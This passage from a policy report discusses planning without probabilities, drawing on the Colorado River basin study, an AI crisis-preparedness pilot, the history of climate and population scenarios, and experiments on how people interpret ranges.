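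The group defined failure separately for water deliveries, electricity, flood control, recreation and wildlife, among other things. Two failures mattered most. One was a Lee Ferry deficit, named after the point where the upper basin ends, in which the upper states deliver less than 75 million acre-feet to the lower ones over ten years. The other was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level, the level below which the water authority that serves Las Vegas could not pump at the time.

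Without new measures, a Lee Ferry deficit occurred at least once in 19% of the futures. Scenario discovery traced most of these failures to two conditions: a long-term average flow below 13.8 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought with an average flow below 11.2 million. Of the futures that failed, 85% met both conditions (the coverage), and of the futures that met both conditions, 87% failed (the density). Out of every 1,000 futures, about 162 met both conditions and failed, about 28 failed without meeting both, and about 24 met both without failing.

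This description included neither demand nor the reservoir rules. The result depended almost entirely on the river, so the states could stop arguing about population growth when they discussed this failure. Lake Mead was vulnerable in much milder conditions, with an average flow below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought below 13 million. The river had already gone through such conditions in the historical record (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*), so even someone who doubted the climate models had a reason to prepare. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the lake could be vulnerable even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past.

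The percentages are less dependable than the failure conditions. The long reconstruction supplied 64% of the futures and the climate models only 6%, because the analysts had more sequences from the reconstruction. They corrected for this by repeating futures from the smaller sets until each of the four sources counted equally, but equal weighting is also a choice. When they tried other weightings, the failure conditions changed only modestly. The 19% would probably have changed more, since by 2060 a Lee Ferry deficit affected 17–25% of the climate-model futures and only about 1% of those from two of the other sources. The bureau warns readers not to treat its results as probabilities.

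### What the remedies changed

The bureau asked the public for remedies and received about 160 proposals, from building desalination plants to paying farmers to use less water. The analysts merged similar proposals, rated them on 17 criteria and assembled four portfolios. The table uses the Bureau of Reclamation's figures to show the share of years between 2041 and 2060 in which the two main failures occurred, across all the futures.

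| Portfolio | Contents | Most water it could add or save (million acre-feet a year) | Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | Lee Ferry deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No new measures | 0 | 19% | 7% |
| A | Everything in B or C | 6.3 | 3% | 2% |
| B | Proven technology, reliable supply | 5.6 | 3% | 2% |
| C | Low energy use, more water left in rivers | 4.7 | 5% | 3% |
| D | Only what B and C share | 4.0 | 6% | 3% |

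Portfolio D contains only the measures that appear in both B and C, which represent rival ideas of how to manage the river. It was the cheapest portfolio, yet it reduced failures at Lake Mead by 13 percentage points, compared with 16 for the largest portfolio. People who disagreed about the river's future, and about what to value, could have started on it together. But fuller reservoirs have less room to absorb a flood, so under portfolio A the share of years with dangerously high flows below Hoover Dam rose from 1% to 4%.

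Building everything in portfolio A as soon as possible would have cost nearly $8 billion a year, much of it wasted if the river stayed healthy. The analysts therefore had the model add measures only when a signpost, or warning sign, appeared. For Lake Mead, the signpost was a lake level of 1,040 feet together with a five-year average flow below 13.35 million acre-feet, which gave about three years' warning. For shortages in the upper basin, where flows vary greatly from year to year, they found no useful signpost, so the model added measures only after a shortage had happened.

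Three years' warning is much shorter than the lead time of most large water projects. A desalination plant on the Californian coast would not have been ready until 2031 even if planning had started in 2013. To reduce the delay, the analysts assumed that planning and construction of every option began in 2013, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. Even so, a signpost could trigger only the options that were ready when it appeared, and there were too few of these to deal with shortages in the lower basin until 2032. The results therefore show how well triggers work when planning and construction have started years in advance. This matters for AI, where the warning may be shorter than three years.

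Even under these generous assumptions, the measures failed in some futures. In follow-up work that Groves and colleagues summarise, Evan Bloom found that the measures would probably be insufficient if planners put the chance of a severe decline in the river at about 30% or more. They would then need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water. Bloom also simulated a planner who starts in 2012 with a 25% probability of severe decline and updates that estimate as the river dries up. By 2040, the planner has ruled out the benign futures but is still unsure how bad the decline is.

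The seven states went on to develop the least-regret measures, but the study did not settle who should give up water in a shortage. The Colorado Sun reported that later talks on the rules for running the reservoirs after 2026 stalled for months. A shared model can help opponents agree on where a plan will fail, but they may still disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to fix it.

### A first pilot for AI

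*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the first attempt to apply this approach to AI policy. The five researchers, working in an AI governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, kept the idea of testing against many futures but used their own judgement instead of a computer model. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in a wide variety of AI crises, leaving aside how likely each crisis was.

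Their scenarios cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, one question is whether AI has begun to improve itself.

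This procedure is meant to prevent scenarios from clustering around whatever worries people at the time. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of 15 planning scenarios that the US government used in the 2000s, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list of national capabilities derived from them was also skewed towards terrorism. The new method favours severe scenarios, because the researchers picked the most severe one whenever several fitted the same combination.

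They described each government capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off the deployment of an AI model. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. A rating starts with three yes-or-no gates. The capability must be applicable, meaning the scenario creates a need for it. It is deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation, and necessary if the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it. The raters then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

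Once it has the ratings, a government can apply whichever decision rule it prefers. The researchers' "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. Another rule counts only scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. A third identifies capabilities with no substitute, and a fourth does the same for only the seven existential scenarios.

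Coordination, which meant mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under most of the rules. The researchers suggest that a government could therefore act before settling its attitude to risk, for example by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its working relationships with AI companies and allies.

The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them share the requirement that a capability be at least partly effective. When the researchers counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployment came first with 32%. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but rarely to decide the outcome, so a government that relied on it alone might have no means of ending the crisis.

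The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and by the definition of "necessary", the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If that is right, a government that builds half of the capabilities may get much less than half of the protection. The count of 12 depends on a broad definition, though, because a capability also counts as necessary if other essential measures depend on it. Loss of control also left the least room for improvisation. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, a government would need the capability and be unable to improvise it, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

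Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers can support only limited conclusions. They built the library of scenarios by hand, and another team would have built a different one. Their ratings are informed guesses for any action that no government has tried. They call leaving the scenarios unweighted "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each kind of future counts. A full set of ratings from several experts would take thousands of judgements. The researchers tried using language models for some of the ratings, but say that somebody must check these against expert ratings before relying on them.

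The library also contains only crisis scenarios, and the researchers say that most of them suit a world of AI take-off much better than one of slow progress. The ratings leave out the money a government spends on preparing, since a capability whose only costs are financial and operational gets the best possible score for side effects. The pilot can therefore show which preparations would be useful in many kinds of emergency, but it can't show that they would be worth their cost if no emergency came, which "no-regret" in the ordinary sense also requires.

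### Planning without a trusted model

Nobody has an equivalent of the Colorado model for AI. Water obeys known physical laws, a century of measurements constrains the simulation, and the upper and lower states could both work with its results. A model for AI policy would have to calculate how much harm a licensing law or 300 more agency staff would prevent at each level of AI capability. Nobody seems to have published a simulation that runs a range of AI policies through thousands of capability paths and scores the harm. Forecasting models like the AI Futures Project's simulate many paths of AI progress, but they are built to estimate when AI will reach particular capabilities.

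Even the Colorado model had a flaw. It placed the demand from small tributaries on the larger rivers, so it exaggerated how much the portfolios would help farmers on those tributaries. The analysts understood the basin well enough to warn readers about this. Someone building an AI policy model would find it much harder to know which of its results to distrust.

Analysts can still use a model to explore assumptions when nobody trusts it as a forecast. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used one this way to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They assembled 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic and energy history of 1950 to 2000, but whose emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, while taxes and subsidies together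 did best otherwise. They then used an algorithm to search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

In a more recent climate study, described by Groves and colleagues, Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies for spreading clean energy technology, using 12 climate scenarios and 300 combinations of assumptions about technology. No single policy performed well in all of these futures. Uncertainty about how technology would develop mattered as much as uncertainty about the climate. This is discouraging for AI policy, where almost all of the uncertainty is about how the technology will develop.

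An exploratory model of AI policy could reproduce past trends in computing power and benchmark scores. But there is no past case of a government containing an AI system that had escaped human control, so historical data would hardly constrain the part of the model that links policy to harm. Two teams could fit models to the same data and recommend opposite policies. Such models would mainly be useful for showing what someone has to believe to prefer one policy to another.

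Planners can also stress-test a plan without a model. In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army adjust after the Cold War, they mark each assumption in a written plan that would make the plan fail if it were wrong. They then ask which of these could fail within the plan's lifetime. This method would suit laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, which the EU, California and New York have all passed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that each law relies on the recipient being able to trace, contain and repair whatever the company reports, and a government could check that assumption this year.

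A ministry can also model the institution, which it knows much better than the future of AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cybersecurity agency can handle 100 serious AI-enabled attacks a month and now sees 40. It plans to start expanding when the number reaches 60, and expansion takes 12 months. If attacks double every *d* months, they rise from 60 to 100 in about 0.74*d* months, so the plan fails if attacks double in less than about 16 months. If the agency starts expanding today, it has about 1.32*d* months before attacks reach 100, so it fails only if they double in less than about nine months. Keeping the trigger at 60 but cutting the expansion time to six months lowers that limit slightly further, to about eight months.

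The choice between expanding today and waiting for the trigger therefore matters only if attacks double every nine to 16 months. Both plans work if growth is slower and fail if it is faster. An official can use that result without predicting when AGI will arrive, and can compare it with the agency's own count of attacks. The model covers only a steady rise in attacks of a familiar kind, so it would not help an official plan for a single attack that the agency could not handle however much it expanded.

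## The record of unweighted ranges in climate and population planning

Since 2000, climate planners have worked with official ranges that have no probabilities attached. Many people have treated one scenario in the range as the forecast. Climate researchers often chose the highest scenario, while users of official population projections have tended to choose the middle one.

### Forty scenarios without odds

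In 1996 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, decided to replace its scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. It published the new set in 2000 in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). SRES set out four storylines about how population, the economy and technology might develop, and used six computer models to turn them into 40 scenarios. The instructions for the report ruled out new climate policies, so no scenario assumed that countries would meet their Kyoto Protocol targets. SRES also left out what it called "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios.

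The IPCC declined to rank the scenarios, writing that there was no "single most likely, 'central', or 'best-guess' scenario". In a footnote about the March 2000 session in Kathmandu that approved the summary, it added that "all scenarios are equally sound". This presumably meant that each one was coherent and properly modelled, but a reader could easily take it to mean that all were equally likely.

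The IPCC also advised users on how to choose from the set. Someone testing an adaptation measure, for instance, might need scenarios with similar emissions but different societies. For national and regional studies, it suggested using the scenarios that best reflected local circumstances, so users had to decide which futures to take seriously.

### The argument in *Nature*

In its next assessment, in 2001, the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century. The previous upper figure had been 3.5°C, and the IPCC did not say how likely the new one was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature*. According to the IPCC (2007), he predicted that users would select scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. He argued that experts should estimate the odds, because decision-makers would otherwise make their own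 estimates without the techniques that experts have for controlling bias.

Two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), which argued that scientists should study all the potential outcomes and stop trying to guess the most likely one. They held that probabilities of social choices are not meaningful. Nobody can run the 21st century many times and count how often people choose coal. There was also a practical obstacle, since according to the IPCC, the lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of putting probabilities on a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to get through review.

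Dessai and Hulme took a position between the two in 2004. They argued that any single scenario has almost no chance of coming true in detail, but that people can still judge one cluster of similar scenarios more likely than another. Such judgements are subjective and do not form an objective probability distribution.

Schneider's prediction about users came true almost at once. Later in July 2001, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper treated 35 of the SRES scenarios as equally likely and published a range of 1.7–4.9°C. Reilly and colleagues used other methods and estimated 1.1–4.5°C. Both ranges had a lower upper limit than the IPCC's, but Wigley and Raper's lower limit was higher than the IPCC's, while Reilly and colleagues' was lower.

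Schneider also needed odds when he testified to the US Senate two years later. In *The Case for Climate Change Action* (Schneider, 2003), he compared a scenario that relied heavily on fossil fuels with one in which clean technology spread quickly. He ran each with a low, middle and high estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. He took 3.5°C as the threshold for dangerous warming. With the high estimate, which had a 10% chance of being too low, both scenarios crossed the threshold around 2040. With the middle estimate, the fossil-fuel scenario also crossed it before 2100.

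The chance of dangerous warming by 2100 was therefore at least 10% in the clean scenario and at least 50% in the fossil-fuel one. Schneider pointed out that his exercise gave no overall probability, because he had no odds for the scenarios. A senator who wanted to know how worried to be had to guess those odds. If *p* is the probability of the fossil-fuel scenario and these are the only two possibilities, the overall chance is at least 10% + 40% × *p*. That minimum is 14% if *p* is 10% and 46% if *p* is 90%.

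Schneider expected researchers to start estimating such odds, and a group at MIT had already tried. But he conceded that the answers would stay "controversial and assumption-bound" for a long time, which was much of his opponents' argument. He was right that users would estimate the odds themselves, and Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that experts had no agreed way to estimate them.

### How the worst case became "business as usual"

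Climate researchers replaced SRES in 2011 with four pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the extra energy the planet would trap by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The IPCC wanted the set to span the published literature, according to RealClimate (2026), a website run by climate scientists.

RCP8.5 was a baseline scenario, which means it assumed no further effort to limit emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it sat at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. In the scenario, carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. Continued growth did not seem far-fetched, because global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and clean energy was expensive, but the pathway was still a worst case.

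Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual" anyway, which suggested that it was the likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather (2019) wrote in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies had focused on it. The habit was older than RCP8.5. In 2009 Schneider himself used "business as usual" for the highest SRES scenario in *The worst-case scenario*, an essay about a world with 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

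Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The limited choice of scenarios probably contributed too. Pielke (2026), a persistent critic of RCP8.5, describes it and two later scenarios as the only official reference scenarios in much of climate research for 15 years. Researchers comparing a world with climate policy to one without it would naturally have used one of these. Other baselines existed, some with emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways, but they were not in the standard set. High-emissions scenarios are also convenient to study because the changes they produce stand out clearly from natural variation.

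Criticism of RCP8.5 built up slowly. In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters told researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, arguing that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

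Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected to the comment and to an earlier piece in which Hausfather had put business-as-usual warming at about 3°C, rather than the 3–5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but did not think this would change much of substance.

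How much the label matters depends on what the scenario is used for. An engineer testing whether a sea wall would survive a very bad future can use RCP8.5 without thinking it likely, but an economist measuring what climate policy has achieved needs a realistic estimate of warming without that policy. Using the worst case as that estimate more than doubles the apparent progress. Expected warming in 2100 has fallen by about 1.7°C when measured from RCP8.5, whereas Hausfather and colleagues measure from the average baseline and get about 0.7°C.

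### The high end in the 2026 scenarios

In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the world's main climate models dropped the highest emissions from its range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their seven new scenarios have names ranging from Very Low to High.

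The table gives the highest scenario in each generation. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran all four through the same simple climate model, so the differences come from the scenarios alone.

| Scenario set | Highest scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES (2000) | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCPs (2011) | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSPs (late 2010s) | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
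| CMIP7 (2026) | High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The new High scenario is still meant to be extreme. In it, countries roll back their climate policies and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly. Between 2024 and 2100 the world emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, half as much as in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues say this is "clearly" not a business-as-usual scenario.

The new scenarios still have no probabilities attached. Other researchers have recently produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say that these rest on subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. Grubler and Nakicenovic's side took a similar position in 2001. But the new set does contain some information about likelihood, including a rough ranking, which SRES lacked. Every scenario has to be plausible, which the designers define as having a non-negligible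 likelihood. They aimed to make High as high as plausible and Very Low as low as plausible, and they expect people to consider these two less likely than the scenarios in between.

It also makes readers more likely to treat the middle scenario as a forecast. The Medium scenario assumes that climate policies stay as they were in 2025 and leads to about 2.9°C of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that nobody should consider it "most likely". But when Hausfather and colleagues estimated how far expected warming had fallen, they used an early version of Medium as the endpoint. That is a reasonable use of a benchmark, though it could lead a reader in a finance ministry to mistake Medium for a forecast.

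People who had read RCP8.5 as a forecast saw its retirement as an admission of error. President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RealClimate replied that climate scientists had planned the change for years and that every new round of modelling gets new scenarios. Hausfather was more conciliatory, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual.

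If emissions follow the High scenario until 2100 and then level off or decline modestly, warming by 2150 would still roughly match what RCP8.5, the old worst case, projected for 2100. Uncertainty about the climate also matters about as much as the choice between the upper scenarios. The 5–95% range of warming for Medium is 2.2–3.9°C, most of which overlaps with the range for High.

### Britain's climate probabilities

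Those percentages reflect a compromise among climate scientists, who give probabilities for how the climate will respond to a given path of emissions but not for the path itself. The UK government built its official projections on this distinction. Its 2002 projections had offered four scenarios without probabilities. The next set, UKCP09, published in 2009, gave the probability of different changes in temperature and rainfall for each 25-kilometre square of the country.

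UKCP09 gave separate probabilities for climate outcomes under low, medium and high emissions scenarios, all taken from SRES. A council could look up the chance that its summers would warm by more than 4°C under medium emissions, but it still had to decide how much weight to give the high-emissions scenario.

*Usable Science?* (Tang and Dessai, 2012) found that the probabilistic method made the projections more credible to users but less relevant to their decisions. *Mini-me* (Porter and Dessai, 2017) traced part of this problem to the scientists, who had pictured users as having the same technical skills as themselves. Some philosophers and statisticians also doubted the probabilities. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth argued in 2015 that climate models could not support trustworthy probabilities in such local detail.

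The government kept the probabilities in the next set of projections, UKCP18, and added individual model simulations as examples of possible futures. The set still covered a range of emissions, but the most detailed simulations, which showed local downpours hour by hour, used only the highest pathway, RCP8.5. A drainage engineer who needed hourly rainfall therefore got data for that pathway alone, however likely it was.

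The British experience only partly supports Schneider. With official climate probabilities, users did not have to invent their own, but many found the official ones hard to use, and they did not help resolve the argument about emissions.

### Population projections and the middle variant

Statistical offices have long published population projections in high, medium and low variants. In the UN's projections, women have on average half a child more in the high variant than in the medium one, and half a child fewer in the low variant. The variants show what would follow from different birth rates, but the half-child gap is a convention and doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

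Most planning uses the middle projection. The trustees of US Social Security, for example, publish low-cost, intermediate and high-cost projections, and newspapers report the intermediate date for when the trust funds will run out. The trustees call the intermediate assumptions their best estimate, so readers who rely on them are following the trustees' guidance. Population planning is therefore clear evidence that people use the middle case when an official body recommends it, but weaker evidence about how they use ranges like SRES, which declined to recommend any scenario.

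The middle case is often wrong. The Norwegian demographer Nico Keilman examined official forecasts and stated his finding in the title of a 2008 paper, *European demographic forecasts have not become more accurate over the past 25 years*. One recurring error was underestimating gains in life expectancy. A government that budgets for pensions on such a forecast will have more pensioners than it planned for. Long-range projections also change considerably between editions. Hausfather notes that the middle-of-the-road population path behind the new climate scenarios reaches 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than in the version from about a decade earlier.

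High and low variants help somewhat, but *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic* (Keilman, Pham and Hetland, 2002) argues that they give a poor indication of how uncertain a forecast is. One reason is that a high variant stays high every year. Suppose the high and low variants for births in a single year enclose 80% of the likely outcomes, and that errors in different years are independent. Over ten years, high and low years would partly cancel out, so the true total would fall between the ten-year totals of the two variants more than 99.9% of the time. Real errors tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the effect smaller in practice. Still, the same pair of variants can be about right for a school planning next year's intake and far too wide for a ministry planning a decade of school building.

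Scenarios for AI can have the same fault. If the slow scenario combines a chip shortage, a lack of new ideas and reluctant customers, it is less likely than any one of those setbacks. A planner who dismisses the scenario may wrongly dismiss each of the setbacks too.

### How far the precedent carries to AI

Unweighted ranges seem to have rarely paralysed planners. Users of SRES and the RCPs mostly chose a scenario and proceeded, guided by its label, the available data and what the producer seemed to endorse. The same influences apply outside climate planning. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the central scenario, continuing progress, is the one most likely to be labelled "business as usual". If somebody publishes detailed job forecasts for that scenario alone, labour ministries will probably plan for it, just as British engineers had to use RCP8.5. A disclaimer would probably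 not stop them, since the one in SRES had little effect.

Planning for the wrong scenario would have consequences much sooner with AI than with climate. In Schneider's comparison, the two emissions scenarios led to similar warming until about 2050 for all but the highest climate sensitivity. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030. A climate planner who picks the wrong scenario usually has years to notice and change course. The AI scenarios diverge by 2030, within the life of a single government programme.

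The process for making climate scenarios is also far too slow for AI policy. The group that designed the CMIP7 set first met in June 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading AI model, and the emissions data came out in September 2026. The previous set took even longer. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that its projections were somewhat out of date before the climate models had finished running them, because 2015 to 2020 had already passed. Climate research could tolerate this delay because global emissions change by a few per cent a year. An AI range produced on that schedule could be obsolete by the time it was published.

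An AI range is also likely to err in the opposite direction from the climate range. The top of the climate range was too high, and it was retired nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticized it. AI forecasters have more often been too cautious, so an official AI range that changed as slowly would probably leave governments underprepared. SRES left out disasters and surprises, and an AI report that did the same could exclude the scenario that most needs preparation.

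Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection partly applies to AI, because a deliberate slowdown would be a social choice. But much of the disagreement between AI forecasters is about technology. An official body could copy the climate scientists' compromise. It could give odds for how fast AI would advance if nobody deliberately slowed it, much as Lifland and colleagues do, without predicting whether anyone will.

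Such odds would deserve less trust than the climate ones, because AI forecasters have no past take-off to test a model against. Climate modellers can test their models against events like the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. Schneider told the Senate that the planet cooled by several tenths of a degree after the eruption, as several groups had predicted. The AI odds would also need frequent revision. The reaction to the end of RCP8.5 suggests that opponents will call each revision an admission of error, even when the publisher announced the schedule years before.

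## Experiments on how people use a range

The climate record shows which scenarios people used, but it is hard to tell why they used them, because labels, data and official advice all influenced them at once. Researchers can test the effect of a range in an experiment by giving it to one group, giving another group something different, and comparing what the groups do. These experiments give some support to the worry about middle-case planning. There is little sign in them that a range stops individuals from acting, but groups that need to cooperate often fail when they don't know where the danger starts.

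### Seeing a peak in the middle

A reader who learns that a quantity will be between 2 and 10 still doesn't know whether 6 is more likely than 9. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) describes three studies of what lay readers assume. Participants were shown ranges and asked whether all the values were equally likely, the middle ones were more likely, or the extremes were. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, about as many people answered "equally likely" as chose the middle, and only a few chose the extremes. People who were good with numbers chose the middle more often, and adding a best estimate to the range also made readers more likely to choose it.

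Other experiments have found a stronger tendency to see the middle of a range as more likely. In *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, McDowell and Kause (2021) showed evidence about medicines to about 1,700 people recruited online. Among those who saw a range, 63% thought the middle values were more likely and 20% thought all the values were equally likely. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* found that people read a temperature range as if its values roughly followed a bell curve.

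Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 psychology students a town's average rainfall and a range around it, such as a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of the average. The students estimated the chance of being within 3, 6 and 9 inches. With a bell curve, the chance of being within 6 inches is about 68%, but someone who spread the 95% evenly would say about 48%. Wide ranges like this one often led students to spread the chances too evenly. More numerate students were more likely to assume an even spread, the opposite of what Dieckmann and colleagues found.

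The subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. Most people know from experience that temperatures usually end up near the middle of the forecast, but nobody has similar experience with AI in 2030. The even split that Dieckmann and colleagues found may therefore be the best guide to how people would read an AI range, although three described scenarios differ somewhat from a numerical range.

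The difference can change which policy a reader chooses. In the invented loss table used earlier for decision rules, a reader who thinks the three scenarios are equally likely would choose expandable capacity. A reader who gives continuing progress a 70% chance and the other two 15% each would plan for continuation, because its expected loss is 20.5, compared with 23.75 for expandable capacity. Two officials could therefore read the same page of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both believe they were following it, and recommend different budgets.

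Readers also interpret a range to fit what they already believe. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann and other researchers report two further studies, one of which used a range for global warming. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people who accepted climate change tended to see the middle or high end of the range as most likely, while people who doubted it tended to see all values as equally likely or the low end as most likely. Skill with numbers did not explain the effect. Similarly, an official who thinks AI is overhyped could presumably read the slow scenario as the likely one.

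The bias shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, for instance with a graph of how likely each value was. A body that declines to give probabilities can't draw that graph, but it can at least avoid calling one scenario the baseline, which readers would probably treat as a best estimate.

### Preferring the middle option

People may also choose the middle scenario even if they don't think it is the most likely. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they offered another group a third camera as well, at $470, 57% chose the $240 model, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the share who took the $240 camera rose from 50% to 72%. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

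If the compromise effect applies to policy, whoever sets the extremes has some control over what officials choose. A civil servant who wants a minister to approve a medium-sized AI agency could add a much larger one to the list of options. The effect would also make middle-case planning harder to correct with better forecasts, since the minister may choose the middle option because it is the easiest to defend.

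It is less clear how strong the effect is for political choices about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, let survey respondents in the US, Germany and Italy choose among three petitions on AI and automation. One promoted the technology, another protected workers from it, and a balanced one did both. Among respondents who had read no political message beforehand, 17% were willing to sign the protective petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the promoting one, so the balanced petition had no advantage. But of the roughly 3% of the whole sample who went on to sign on the public website, 52% signed the balanced petition. Nobody saw only two petitions, so it is unclear whether these signers wanted a compromise or liked what the balanced petition proposed.

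### Choosing a policy with scenarios

The experiment closest to this report's central question compared scenarios with forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would serve several goals under a lot of uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of strategies with a computer tool, which presented the future as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

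Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well across the full range of futures significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This evidence suggests that scenarios led people away from planning for the middle case.

However, the experiment's conditions favoured scenarios. The tool showed participants how each strategy would perform in each future, whereas readers of an official AI report have to guess. Participants also had to recommend something, so the experiment could hardly have detected a tendency to put off the decision. Lempert helped develop robust decision making, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

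A range could also make people less confident in any decision, which might lead to paralysis. Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the research on managers' judgement and found only three experiments, all with students. Schoemaker found in 1993 that scenarios made people less sure, but Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Their participants also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

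Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with practitioners, reported in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2014). The experiments concerned transport infrastructure, which takes years to build and lasts for decades. The companies and agencies taking part intended to use the four scenarios in their own planning, according to *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016). Two to six days before a workshop, and before seeing any scenario, each participant judged whether to invest in various pieces of infrastructure. The researchers compared these judgements with the participants' later ones.

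Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. Their view of an investment improved if it was useful in the scenario they had just worked through, and worsened if it was not. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments, which they could adjust later. This is good evidence that using several scenarios does not cause paralysis, because experienced people with real projects in mind kept making decisions. The results also suggest that the staff of a ministry that worked through only the continuing-progress scenario would probably come to favour whatever is useful in that scenario.

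### Detailed stories seem more likely

Scenario writers add detail to help readers imagine a future. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, but readers often judge it more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, even though a suspension can't be less likely than a story that includes it.

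Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring the predictions of political experts, found a similar problem with sets of scenarios. He asked experts to imagine in detail how various political futures, including the break-up of Canada, might come about. They then judged so many futures likely that the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the open-minded, eclectic thinkers, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests.

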